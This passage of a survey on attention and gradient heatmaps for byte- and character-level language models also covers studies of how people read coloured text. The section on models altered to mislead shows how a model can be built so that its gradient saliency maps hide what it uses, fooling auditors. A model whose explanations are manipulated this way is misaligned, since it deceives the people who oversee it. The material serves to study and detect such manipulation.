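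Passing a randomisation test is a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights are randomised and still rank the characters wrongly. A map can also fail the test without being faulty. In a recurrent network, the influence of early characters often fades whether the weights are trained or random, so a correct map would highlight the last few characters in both cases. A deletion test on the trained and randomised networks could show whether they use the text differently.

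### Models altered to mislead

Gradients can also misrepresent a model that predicts accurately. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a trained model with a second one whose gradients were large and irrelevant to the task, for example concentrated on words like "the". The second model hardly affected the predictions but dominated the gradients. On sentiment analysis, sentence-pair tasks and question answering, the merged models produced misleading saliency maps and disrupted input reduction and gradient-guided word swaps. The models took words and subword tokens as input.

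The three-character model shows how little it takes. Let v₃ be the third character's value, which is −1, and add a tiny, fast wave to the output:

S + 0.001 × sin(10,000 × v₃)

The added wave changes the output by at most 0.001, but its slope at v₃ = −1 is about −9.5. This raises the gradient norm of the third character from 0.18 to 9.4 and its gradient×input score from −0.10 to 9.4. The least important character now has a far larger score than the other two, although a deletion test would give almost the same results as before.

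Integrated gradients have some protection because their scores must add up to the actual change in output, and the wave's true share is less than 0.001. But a program has to approximate the integral, and with 20 evenly spaced points, the wave would wrongly add about 0.47 to the third character's score. The scores would then add up to nearly 1 when the output changed by only 0.5, so comparing their sum with the output change would reveal the error.

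Defenders of gradients can reply that the altered map correctly measures sensitivity, since the model does react sharply to tiny movements of that embedding. They can also point out that somebody had to build the model this way, since ordinary training would not be expected to produce such a wave, and that developers who examine their own models are not trying to deceive themselves. The second reply doesn't help an outside auditor, who may receive a model from a company with an interest in hiding what the model uses.

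The defence that an altered model is a different model and may need a different explanation also applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention maps. It is weaker for the merged model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary learned its own way of making predictions, but the merged model still contains the original computation and relies on it, so its gradient map has changed even though the basis for its predictions has hardly changed.

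### Decomposition against gradients in language models

Recent comparisons use much larger models, all with subword tokens. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose DePass, a method that does not use gradients. It divides the vector at each position into one part per input token, then moves these parts between positions using the model's own attention weights, held fixed. Between attention steps, a transformer passes each position's vector through a set of neurons, and DePass divides each neuron's output among the tokens according to how strongly their parts activate it. The tokens' final scores add up to the logit of the chosen output.

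Hong and colleagues compared DePass with three gradient methods, including gradient×input and integrated gradients, and with three ways of combining attention weights. The models had to complete facts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", or work out which of two people receives something. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DePass had substantially higher comprehensiveness than all six other methods. The methods were about equal on sufficiency, with attention slightly ahead.

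They measured the change in probability relative to its original value:

|p(x) − p(x′)| / p(x)

where x′ is the altered prompt. The absolute value counts a rise in confidence as a loss. By this formula, reducing the question about Tesla to "did" would count as a 17% change for the worse.

The results for DePass itself also show how sensitive short prompts are to deletion. On the factual task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens changed the probability by an average of 80.8%. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% still changed it by 43.5%. Either DePass scored those tokens too low or the damage to the prompt itself changed the probability, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

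For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the output "Paris", integrated gradients gave "capital" a score of 0.84 and "France" a score of 0.00. The zero for "France" is hard to believe. DePass, which uses a different scale, gave the two words 8.94 and 5.06. For the output "known", the DePass score for "France" fell to 1.80, while the attention scores were the same as for "Paris".

DePass holds attention fixed, so in the three-character model it would give the same scores as multiplying each attention weight by its value. It would therefore also miss the first character's effect on the output.

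DePass can score a word as one unit, which would suit character-level models, but the score differs from the sum of its tokens' separate scores. In a prompt about Danielle Darrieux, the three tokens of the surname scored 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 separately, a total of 6.05, but 4.12 as one unit. Memory is another obstacle, because DePass stores a vector for every pair of positions, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length, as an attention map's does.

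*GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients for finding influential tokens in language models and in models that also process images. It found integrated gradients the most reliable, whereas Liu and colleagues' Scopes usually outperformed integrated gradients. Most of these studies introduce a method of their own, and they alter the text in different ways, so the ranking of gradient methods remains unsettled.

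### Scores that cluster on the latest tokens

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, report that their integrated gradients were usually too concentrated on the most recent token and warn readers to be careful with them. If that were generally true, a gradient map of a long text would show little about any part of the text except its end.

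The warning applies to an unusual case. Huang and Hahn explained part of the internal state of GPT-2 Small, a subword model, rather than its predictions. They also held the attention weights fixed, so no gradients passed through them, and used only 10 points for the integral. In the layer they examined most closely, five of the eleven parts of the state mainly held information about the last few tokens, so a map concentrated on recent tokens would be correct for those parts.

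*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found a similar pattern. The words with the highest scores for next-word prediction clustered near the end of the text. Most models had a second peak at the very beginning, but Mamba, which doesn't use attention, had none. This fits the earlier explanation that attention sinks raise the scores of the first tokens.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied language models that can fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, not only at the end. The gradients were larger near the masked question, wherever it stood. The paper's other experiments had already found that these models favor nearby text, and it presents the gradients as further evidence. In these models, the clustering of large gradients near the mask probably reflects how the model behaves.

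The attribution method can also affect where high scores fall. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared the top scores from six attribution methods on two BERT-type classifiers. Integrated gradients spread their top scores more evenly across positions than plain gradients did, but tended to score full stops above commas. The method whose results differed most from the others was also the most biased. Since the methods were applied to the same classifiers, these differences can't all come from the models.

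In a character-level model, high scores for recent characters are often correct. After "The perplexi", the letters of the unfinished word are the best evidence for "n", so a map that gave them low scores would be suspicious. A bias towards recent text is easier to detect at the start of a new word. If the map after "The perplexing cat sat on the " highlights only "the ", replacing "cat" with "ship" and comparing the predicted letters would show whether the map has missed an effect of "cat".

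## Analyses of byte-level and character-level transformers

A few researchers have applied attention and gradient maps to models that take characters or bytes as input. The patterns they found mostly align with words, although the input contains no unit larger than a character.

### Attention to the spaces between words

In *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020) trained a character-level model to translate Finnish into English. The model is an LSTM with a single attention head between its encoder and decoder, not a transformer. Its attention map presents the same difficulty as a transformer's, because every encoder state mixes information from many letters. The researchers placed a separator character between neighbouring words and punctuation marks.

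Each time the model wrote a character, it gave one source character the highest attention weight, and in 31.4% of cases that character was a separator. If the highest weights fell on characters at random, Finnish words would have to average only about two letters to produce that share, so the model clearly favours separators. Read literally, the attention map would mean that the translation depends heavily on spaces.

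A more likely explanation is that the state at a separator contains information about the word before it. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a word from a network's internal vectors. They gave the probes the vector at one character, the mean of all the word's vectors, or the output of an untrained, randomly initialized LSTM run over those vectors in order. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the third of the encoder's seven layers.

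| Input to the probe | Sense of an ambiguous word | Grammatical case | Singular or plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 81.9% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| Last character | 80.3% | 54.7% | 72.0% |
| Mean of all characters | 79.9% | 58.4% | 75.3% |
| Random LSTM over all characters | 83.9% | 90.6% | 95.5% |

For case and number, the last character is the separator. Its vector alone predicts both poorly, so the model spreads this information over the word. But Finnish marks case and number with endings, so the large gain from the random LSTM may simply come from the probe recognising the ending when it receives the letters' vectors in order.

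Tang and colleagues also retrained the model so that it could attend only to separators. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 17.2 to 16.0. A subword model restricted to the last token of each word fell further, from 16.9 to 14.3. Separators can therefore carry most of the information the translation needs. But retraining may have moved more information into them, so this result doesn't establish how much they carried in the original model.

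Some transformer heads put their attention weight on separators when they have no useful information to contribute. Tang and colleagues argue that this behavior can't explain their result, because their model has only one attention head, which must supply the decoder with the source text.

### How much ByT5 relies on the source text

Edman, Sarti and colleagues compared the byte-level model ByT5 with its subword counterpart mT5 on translation in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2024). They fine-tuned both models on 400 to 250,000 sentence pairs. ByT5 scored higher on chrF++, which counts matching characters and words, and its lead reached about 10 points with only 400 pairs.

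They then used gradients to study ByT5. When the model writes a byte, it can draw on the source sentence and on the translation it has written so far. Edman and colleagues took the gradient of the next byte's probability with respect to each input byte's embedding and computed

source share = sum of ‖gᵢ‖ over the source ÷ sum of ‖gᵢ‖ over both texts

The source share reduces a whole heatmap to one number per generated byte. In the translation "I study international relations.", it jumped at the start of each word and fell within the word. It also declined over the sentence, so Edman and colleagues divided each value by the average for the same position in the sentence. After this adjustment, the share still fell within words in every language pair. For languages in the Latin script, it levelled off around the third letter. Russian also levelled off around the third letter, which is the sixth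 byte because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and until then the share rose and fell with each letter.

Edman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that ByT5 models words implicitly. It could also arise because the source matters most when the next byte is hard to guess. Wang and colleagues measured this difficulty in BYTE-1B, their 1-billion-parameter byte-level language model. The model gave 56.6% of the bytes in its test text a probability above 0.93, and only 7.4% a probability below 1 in 16. The difficult bytes were concentrated near the boundaries of word-like pieces. After "rel", English spelling leaves ByT5 few ways to continue, whether it selected "relations" in advance or is narrowing down the options letter by letter.

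Predictable spelling can't be the whole explanation, however. Edman and colleagues took a model fine-tuned to translate German into English and gave it Dutch or Limburgish sentences instead. The output was still English, but the source share declined smoothly within each word, without the sharp early peak. The peak also grew sharper as the number of German training sentences increased. Edman and colleagues suggest that ByT5 had memorised which German and English words go together, so it could finish a familiar word while relying less on the source.

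The source share does not reflect the size of the gradients, so a share of 20% may occur whether the total influence is strong or close to zero. It also adds up norms over all the bytes written so far, and their number grows with every step, which may explain part of the decline over a sentence. The correction for sentence position largely removes this second problem from the comparison within words.

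ByT5 can also work letter by letter when a task requires it. Edman and colleagues replaced the names in their German test sentences with random letters and counted how often the models copied them correctly. With 400 training pairs, ByT5 copied 91% correctly and mT5 25%. With 250,000 pairs, ByT5 copied 92% and mT5 71%. These strings would make a good test for gradient maps because every letter has to come from the source. A faithful map should keep a high source share to the end of the string, and its highest score should move along the source one letter at a time.

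### Copying in a byte-level transformer

Wang and colleagues used a copying task to find which positions BYTE-1B attends to. Each prompt contained an instruction to copy a phrase, then the phrase, then the copy. They used ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with and without the spaces. For each byte of the copy, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and phrases and rescaled the weights on the original phrase to sum to 1.

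In the intermediate layers, the attention map has vertical bands because several bytes in a row attend to the same few positions, mostly near the ends of words. Copying letter by letter would produce a diagonal line, since the highest weight would move to a new source letter at each step. The bands appear even without spaces, so the model doesn't depend on spaces to find these positions. However, averaging over heads may hide individual heads that do copy letter by letter.

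BYTE-1B adds learned vectors for short strings of neighbouring bytes to each byte's embedding, and most of its layers use a convolution 16 bytes wide instead of ordinary attention. Information about the whole word "quiet" can therefore reach the vector at its last letter before any weight appears in an attention map.

The added vectors also complicate gradient maps, because a gradient with respect to the combined vector at a position is a score for a short string rather than for one byte. Replacing the "t" in "quiet" changes the combined vector at the "t" and may change those at the next few positions, so a single-byte score has to include the gradients at all of these positions.

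#### Running later layers on averages

An attention map can't show whether these word-like summaries are enough for the rest of the computation. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how a trained BYTE-1B runs, without retraining it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A separate byte-level model with 200 million parameters divides the prompt into spans, starting a new one at each byte it finds hard to predict. The spans average about four bytes.
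2. Before a chosen block of layers, the program averages the vectors in each span.
3. The layers in the block process only these averages.
4. The program adds the resulting change to the original vector of each byte, always using the latest span that is already complete.

When the block covered layers 21 to 27 of the model's 28, scores on language and image tasks stayed close to the unchanged model's. Blocks that began before about layer 17 reduced performance more. The same procedure reduced the performance of Wang and colleagues' subword model for nearly every choice of layers.

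Late layers of BYTE-1B therefore seem able to work at a coarser resolution than single bytes. The experiment doesn't show that the positions that receive the most attention are sufficient, because the averages include every byte of a span and each byte keeps its own vector alongside the new information. It would also help to know how well the model does if it skips layers 21 to 27. If the scores hardly changed, the success of the averages would be weak evidence of what they contain.

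The comparison with the subword model is less informative than it looks because the procedure removed far more detail from that model. Each of its spans merged about four tokens, and a token in Wang and colleagues' training text averages 4.6 bytes, so a span covered about 18 bytes, compared with four for BYTE-1B.

#### A coloured byte can stand for a word

If an attention map from a late layer is darkest on the "t" of "quiet", Tang and colleagues' results and the copying maps both suggest that the colour is evidence about the whole word, or at least about several of its letters. Adding up the attention weights within each word is therefore less misleading than colouring single letters. The sum is still approximate, because the vector at the "t" can also contain information from earlier words.

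Replacing letters can help show whether a heatmap's colour reflects individual letters or the word they form. Changing "quiet" to "quieb" leaves the word recognisable, while changing it to "small" replaces the word entirely. If only the second change affects the output, the colour reflects the word rather than its individual letters. Gradient maps need this check less because they trace the output back to each letter's own embedding. Models like BYTE-1B are an exception because neighbouring letters contribute to their input vectors.

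### Models that group bytes into patches

Hierarchical models are designed to produce the kind of word-like summaries that BYTE-1B forms during training. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni et al., 2026) describes the best-known example, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which divides text into patches averaging about four bytes. A small local encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, and a much larger global transformer processes these vectors. A local decoder then combines the global transformer's output with the individual bytes to predict the next byte.

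A separate small language model decides where patches begin. At each position i, it estimates a probability p(v) for every possible byte v given the text before it, and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

Hᵢ = −[p(0) log p(0) + p(1) log p(1) + … + p(255) log p(255)]

Akylzhanov (2026) explains in *KazByte* that BLT starts a new patch wherever the next-byte entropy Hᵢ is above a fixed threshold. The start of a word usually begins a patch, and a predictable ending usually stays in the same patch as the bytes before it.

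Bolmo, the converted model by Minixhofer and colleagues, also pools bytes into patches, but Zhang and colleagues note that its local encoder and decoder are recurrent. H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that both BLT and Bolmo use one layer on bytes, then 16 to 32 on patches, then 4 to 9 on bytes again.

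Most layers in such a model therefore have attention maps with one cell per patch. As with subword tokens, dividing a patch's weight among its letters would add no information. In Bolmo, the layers that process bytes have no attention weights to display. A gradient map still gives every byte a score, because the derivatives pass back through the patch vectors to the byte embeddings.

The route that information takes also depends on a byte's position in its patch. Partway through a patch, BLT's decoder uses the global transformer's vector for the previous patch. It can use the current patch's vector only at the last byte. Suppose " cat" forms one patch. When the model predicts the "t", "c" and "a" can influence the prediction only through the decoder's own layers. When it predicts what follows "cat", all three letters can also act through the global transformer. An attention map of the global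 transformer therefore leaves out the letters that matter most for predicting the "t".

Kallini and colleagues also trained a faster version of BLT that fills in a block of several masked bytes together. An explanation of one byte then depends on which other bytes in the block the model has already filled in, so a heatmap has to show which step it explains as well as which byte.

### Edits that move a patch boundary

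A gradient describes small changes to the embeddings, with the patches held in place. A real edit can move the boundaries too. Let b be the boundaries for a text x, and b′ those for the edited text x′. The total effect of the edit has two parts:

S(x′, b′) − S(x, b) = [S(x′, b) − S(x, b)] + [S(x′, b′) − S(x′, b)]

The first bracket is the effect of substituting the new byte while keeping the old boundaries, and the gradient estimates only this part. The second is the effect of moving the boundaries, which the gradient omits because a boundary is either present or absent, and a very small change to an embedding doesn't move it.

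A small example shows how large the missing part can be. Four bytes have the values 1, 3, 2 and 6. The model averages the values in each patch and adds up the averages. The entropy at the third byte is 1.6 and the threshold is 1.5, so a second patch starts there:

S = (1 + 3)/2 + (2 + 6)/2 = 6

The derivative with respect to the second value is 0.5. Replacing the second byte with one whose value is 3.2 should therefore raise the output by 0.1. But the new byte makes the third one easier to predict, and its entropy falls to 1.4. All four bytes now form a single patch:

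S = (1 + 3.2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.05

The output falls by 2.95. The new value contributed +0.1, as the gradient predicted, and the lost boundary contributed −3.05.

BLT places boundaries using the entropy at each position, which depends on all the text before it. Changing one byte can therefore move any later boundary, even one far from the edit. In a model that cuts only at spaces, boundaries change only when an edit adds or removes a space.

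Integrated gradients don't solve the problem. If the program keeps the text's boundaries fixed from the baseline to the text, the scores add up to S(x, b) minus the output for the baseline with those same boundaries. The baseline would normally have different boundaries, and the scores leave out the effect of that difference on the output.

Researchers can measure the two parts separately by running the edited text twice, once with the original boundaries and once with new boundaries chosen by the model. This works for replacements, but after a deletion they must first decide how the original boundaries apply to the shorter text.

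H-Net's learned boundaries reduce the problem but probably don't remove it. Gradients can train the boundaries only if the output depends on them through some continuous quantity, such as a score for each possible boundary that also scales the patch vectors. A gradient map can then include some of the boundaries' influence, which a map of BLT leaves out entirely. But each possible boundary is still either used or not, and an edit that reverses that decision can change the output abruptly. The gradient may give a poor estimate of such an edit's effect, and the same two runs would show the size of the error.

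### Returning attention or feed-forward layers to bytes

Edman and Fraser asked whether grouping bytes harms a model's ability to work with letters. They trained small 12-layer English models from scratch. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. In the hierarchical models, a word-level step updates only the vectors at word boundaries.

The models were tested on CUTE, a benchmark of letter manipulation. The CUTE scores in the table are averages over two training methods, one using only CUTE examples and the other using ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples mixed in. The general score is the average of scores on three standard benchmarks.

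| Model | Character tasks (CUTE) | General benchmarks | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers on bytes | 62.6 | 41.2 | 1.00 |
| Ten middle layers on words | 0.1 | 39.8 | 2.17 |
| Same, with attention returned to bytes | 44.0 | 39.7 | 1.31 |
| Same, with feed-forward returned to bytes | 2.6 | 39.2 | 1.43 |
| Subword model | 29.3 | 42.4 | 2.21 |

Returning the attention steps to bytes restored most of the lost performance, while returning the feed-forward steps restored almost none. This makes sense because swapping two letters requires moving information between positions, and only attention does that. Adding byte-level feed-forward steps to byte-level attention still raised the score from 44.0 to 62.6. After training on CUTE examples alone, the model with byte-level attention spelled words almost as well as the pure byte model (98.6% against 99.2%), but it swapped letters correctly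 only 31.7% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the byte model.

A heatmap would not have revealed this. The model with ten word-level layers does about as well on general benchmarks as the others, and a map of one of its answers might highlight the relevant words, but it would not show that the model can't spell them. A gradient map also can't separate attention from feed-forward steps, because it combines all the routes. Edman and Fraser could separate them because they changed one kind of step and left the other alone. However, their scores don't show which letters a model used in a particular word.

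The comparison uses separately trained models, so it measures what each design can learn, not what one trained model relies on. The score of 0.1 also exaggerates the limits of hierarchical models. It is far below the subword model's score, which suggests that this small model never learned the tasks. A hierarchical model with 24 layers, six of them on bytes, scored 59.0, while the pure byte model scored 76.6. When both were trained only on CUTE examples, the gap narrowed to 91.6 against 97.5.

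The best place for the word-level layers is also uncertain. With six word-level layers out of 12, the hierarchical model with most of its byte-level layers after the word-level ones scored highest, at 50.8. With 12 out of 24, the same arrangement scored lowest of the four, at 63.4, and the model with its word-level layers near the end scored highest, at 71.5.

The 24-layer result agrees better with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which BYTE-1B kept most of its performance, including on CUTE, when its late layers worked on averages. BYTE-1B had already processed the letters in 20 byte-level layers by then, whereas Edman and Fraser's weakest model had only one byte-level layer before its word-level layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word, one layer at a time, in a trained pure byte model would show which of its layers depend on that attention.

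## Studies of how people read text heatmaps

People can misread a heatmap's colours even when it closely matches the model's computation. Researchers have tested how people read coloured words and sentences, but no published experiment appears to compare heatmaps at levels as fine as single characters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, compares several kinds of highlighting, but none finer than tokens. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) uses colour to mark doubtful statements and compares highlighted words with highlighted phrases. Any conclusions about characters must therefore be inferred from these larger units.

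### Different ratings for the same colour

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background, and a stronger red meant a higher score. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They believed that the scores came from a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had drawn them at random. Any consistent link between the ratings and a property such as word length must therefore come from the readers.

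The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from the effects of other properties and to account for people who give high ratings in general. Colour had by far the strongest effect. But for words of the same colour, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rise at first because longer words have a larger coloured area.

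Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, so people seem to have mixed in their own view of what mattered. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, saying they couldn't see why it would be important. Readers might well underrate a dark "e" in a character heatmap for the same reason.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German, with a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with real integrated gradients scores. The last column of the table lists the properties, other than the colour itself, that significantly affected ratings of an ordinary heatmap.

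| Study | People | Ratings | Scores | Other properties that affected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sentiment | 50 | 7,500 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of sentences, sentiment of the word, rank of its colour in the sentence |
| German, fact-checking | 25 | 3,750 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of sentences, position in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role |
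| English, sentiment | 60 | 9,000 over three displays | Integrated gradients | Word length, word frequency, rank of its colour in the sentence |

Only word length had an effect in all three studies. The effect of rank means that people judge a colour partly by comparing it with the others in the sentence. For example, one participant rated "Absolutely" a 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest of four.

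The third study also tested two other displays. One used the first study's results to adjust the colours, making a word paler if people were likely to overrate it and darker if they were likely to underrate it. This removed the effect of sentence order, but word length now distorted ratings in a new way. The other display replaced colours with bars of equal width, which removed the effect of word length. Most of the other biases remained with both displays. The effect of rank persisted even with bars, although each bar had a fixed top and bottom for comparison.

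Bars may also be unpopular. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 articles each, with attention weights shown as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated background colour 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.75. They found none of the formats very helpful. The study didn't measure whether they read the weights correctly, so people could still read bars more accurately than colours, even if they prefer colours.

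### The influence of neighbouring colours

In a character heatmap, every letter has coloured neighbours that belong to the same word. The closest evidence on how neighbours affect readers comes from *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. In this 2023 paper, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested whether the colour of "New" changes how important people think "York" is. In their study, 100 crowdworkers rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Some saw random scores and others saw SHAP scores.

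With random scores, a neighbour on the left in the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards the neighbour's score. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a pale word next to a dark, unrelated one seemed even less important. With SHAP scores, neighbours on the right in the same phrase also sometimes pulled the rating towards their own score and sometimes pushed it away. These effects were much weaker than that of the word's own colour. With random scores, the test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect.

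The letters of a word belong together even more closely than "New" and "York", so one dark letter may make the rest of its word look more important. But it could also draw attention to itself. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes highlights as cues that people notice before they start to read closely, and whose effect depends on their density and contrast. A single dark letter in a pale word has high contrast and low density, so readers might conclude that the model used only that letter. For an attention map, this would often be wrong, because one letter's position can hold information about the whole word.

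### Highlighted words and highlighted sentences

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested whether larger units are easier to use. Participants classified film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each person labelled 50 texts with no highlights, with highlighted tokens or with highlighted sentences. The highlights covered the 10% of each text that scored highest for a BERT classifier.

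| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: minutes for 50 texts | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: minutes for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35 | 62% | 38 |
| Tokens | 80% | 35 | 61% | 52 |
| Sentences | 84% | 35 | 65% | 34 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentence highlights are significantly more effective than token highlights, but their accuracy results only suggest this. The p-values for tokens against sentences were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above the 0.017 threshold the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons.

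The difference in time on the Wikipedia articles is larger, but only 12 people saw token highlights and 15 saw sentence highlights, and their times varied widely (standard deviations of 27 and 19 minutes). On the film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlights. The task was to find the correct label, so the results measure how useful the highlights were, not how well people understood the model.

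The "token" highlights covered whole words. BERT's tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", but Zafar and colleagues gave each word the average score of its pieces to spare readers the complexity of these splits. This was sensible for their purpose, but the study therefore contains no evidence on how people read coloured fragments of words.

Highlighting whole sentences marks many words that the model didn't need. Zafar and colleagues removed units of text in order of their SHAP scores until BERT's prediction changed. For film reviews, they had to remove an average of 15% of the text when the units were tokens and 61% when they were sentences. Highlighting whole words would probably mark unneeded letters in the same way, though how many depends on the model.

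### Descriptions in place of colours

Saliency scores can also be described in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps of integrated gradients with two kinds of description. In one, a program inserted high-scoring words and phrases into fixed sentence templates. In the other, GPT-3.5 received the text with the scores in brackets and wrote an explanation. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw a text with one of these explanations and guessed which label BERT had given the text. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

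| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, film reviews that BERT got wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Correct guesses, news topics | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct guesses, news topics that BERT got wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness, news topics | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding, news topics | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

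The texts that BERT misclassified are the most informative, because people could guess BERT's label for the others just by reading them. On the misclassified texts, GPT-3.5's descriptions helped most for film reviews and least for news. Yet people rated them the most helpful on news as well, so ratings of helpfulness don't reliably show what people learn about a model.

GPT-3.5 also misreported some scores. It changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one description, and it interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film reviews. A negative score meant that a word counted against BERT's label, but GPT-3.5 sometimes took it as a sign of negative sentiment. It also corrected small typos when it quoted the text. That would be a serious fault in a description of a character-level model, because the user may want to investigate the misspelling itself.

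The templates can't misreport a score, but they omit most of them. Feldhus and colleagues' search also joins neighbouring high-scoring tokens into longer phrases. It might return "-less" as one unit if it were applied to letters, but nobody appears to have tried this.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlighted words with written explanations of why a product review looked fake. The 166 participants rated the written explanations better for understanding, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But the written explanations don't describe the scores shown by the highlights. They come from a language model prompted to judge the review itself and to give the kinds of reasons people had mentioned in interviews. The study therefore supports using such text to help shoppers think about reviews, but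 it is not evidence that readers learned what the original classifier had used.

### Pale letters and mixed signs

The earlier example of "not extraordinarily bad" shows why faint colours are a problem. If the strongest letters in the phrase get the darkest colour, every letter of "extraordinarily" is coloured at only 13% of full strength, even though the word has the highest total.

To see this, a reader would have to add up 15 pale cells. The word-length effect suggests that people respond to the size of a coloured area. Responding to size is an error in a word heatmap, but it could help in a letter heatmap, where a word's total depends on both the strength of the colour and the number of letters. It is unlikely to help enough, since colour affected ratings far more than length did. Some of Schuff and colleagues' participants also treated very light colours as a separate category from no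 colour, though the scores differed only slightly.

Heatmaps may be easier to read when they colour fewer units. *DxHF* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. But if a tool colours only the letters that score above a threshold, a long word such as "extraordinarily" may lose all its colour because its score is spread over many letters. Adding up the letter scores in each word before applying the threshold would avoid this.

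Opposite signs are harder to display. In the same example, a typical map of "not" would have one red letter and two blue ones. Schuff and colleagues used only shades of red, so their results don't show how people would combine red and blue. A reader might apply the first letter's colour to the whole word or conclude that the letters cancel out.

People use both letters and whole words when they read. *Change detection versus change localization for faces, houses, and words* describes the word superiority effect, in which people recognise a letter better inside a word than alone. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, altered texts to remove the information in individual letters, word shapes or sentence context. Each source added a fixed number of words per minute to reading speed, whether or not the others were available. This research alone therefore doesn't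 rule out a letter display.

Colouring each letter can affect how well people read. *On the Role of Color in Reading and Comprehension Tasks* reports an experiment with children and adults, with and without dyslexia, who read text that was either a single colour or changed colour with every word, half word, syllable or letter. The size of the coloured unit strongly influenced reading time, errors and comprehension. The colours did not represent scores, but a character heatmap also splits words into differently coloured parts, so it may make text harder to read too.

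### Choosing a display for character scores

The table compares four ways to display the same character scores. Its entries are inferences, because no study has tested these displays against each other.

| Display | Main advantage | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A colour for each letter | Shows where the scores are | The total for a word with many pale letters |
| One colour for each word | Easy to read and compare | Which letters mattered, and opposite signs that cancel |
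| One colour for each stem, prefix or ending | Can separate "un-" from "intended" | Differences within a part, and cues that cross its boundaries |
| Words first, with letters on request | Keeps the page readable without discarding letter scores | Letters in words that nobody opens |

A heatmap that colours whole stems and endings assumes a linguist's division of the word. In the Finnish word "olivat", the letter "v" scored highest for Godin and colleagues' LSTM, but such a heatmap would colour the whole ending "-vat" and so look more sensible than the original scores. This makes it convenient for testing an idea about grammar, but it could mislead readers who want to find out whether the model uses grammar at all.

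Showing words first and letters on request seems the best default for most users, provided that the tool marks words whose letters have both positive and negative scores. The letter scores in "not", for example, add up to zero, so without a mark the word would have no colour and few people would open it. The tool could mark these words with a small bar above for the positive total and another below for the negative total. Bars would also avoid the word-length bias that Schuff and colleagues found, although Carvallo and colleagues' experts might not like them.

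Someone looking for a misspelling or a planted symbol, however, needs the letters from the start.

Researchers could use Schuff and colleagues' method to compare displays directly. They could show people the same character scores in each display, ask them to rate letters and words, and check how much word length, neighbouring colours and mixed signs distort the ratings. With a model trained on a planted character, they could also ask people to predict what happens when that character is deleted. This would test whether a display that people find easy to read also helps them understand the model.
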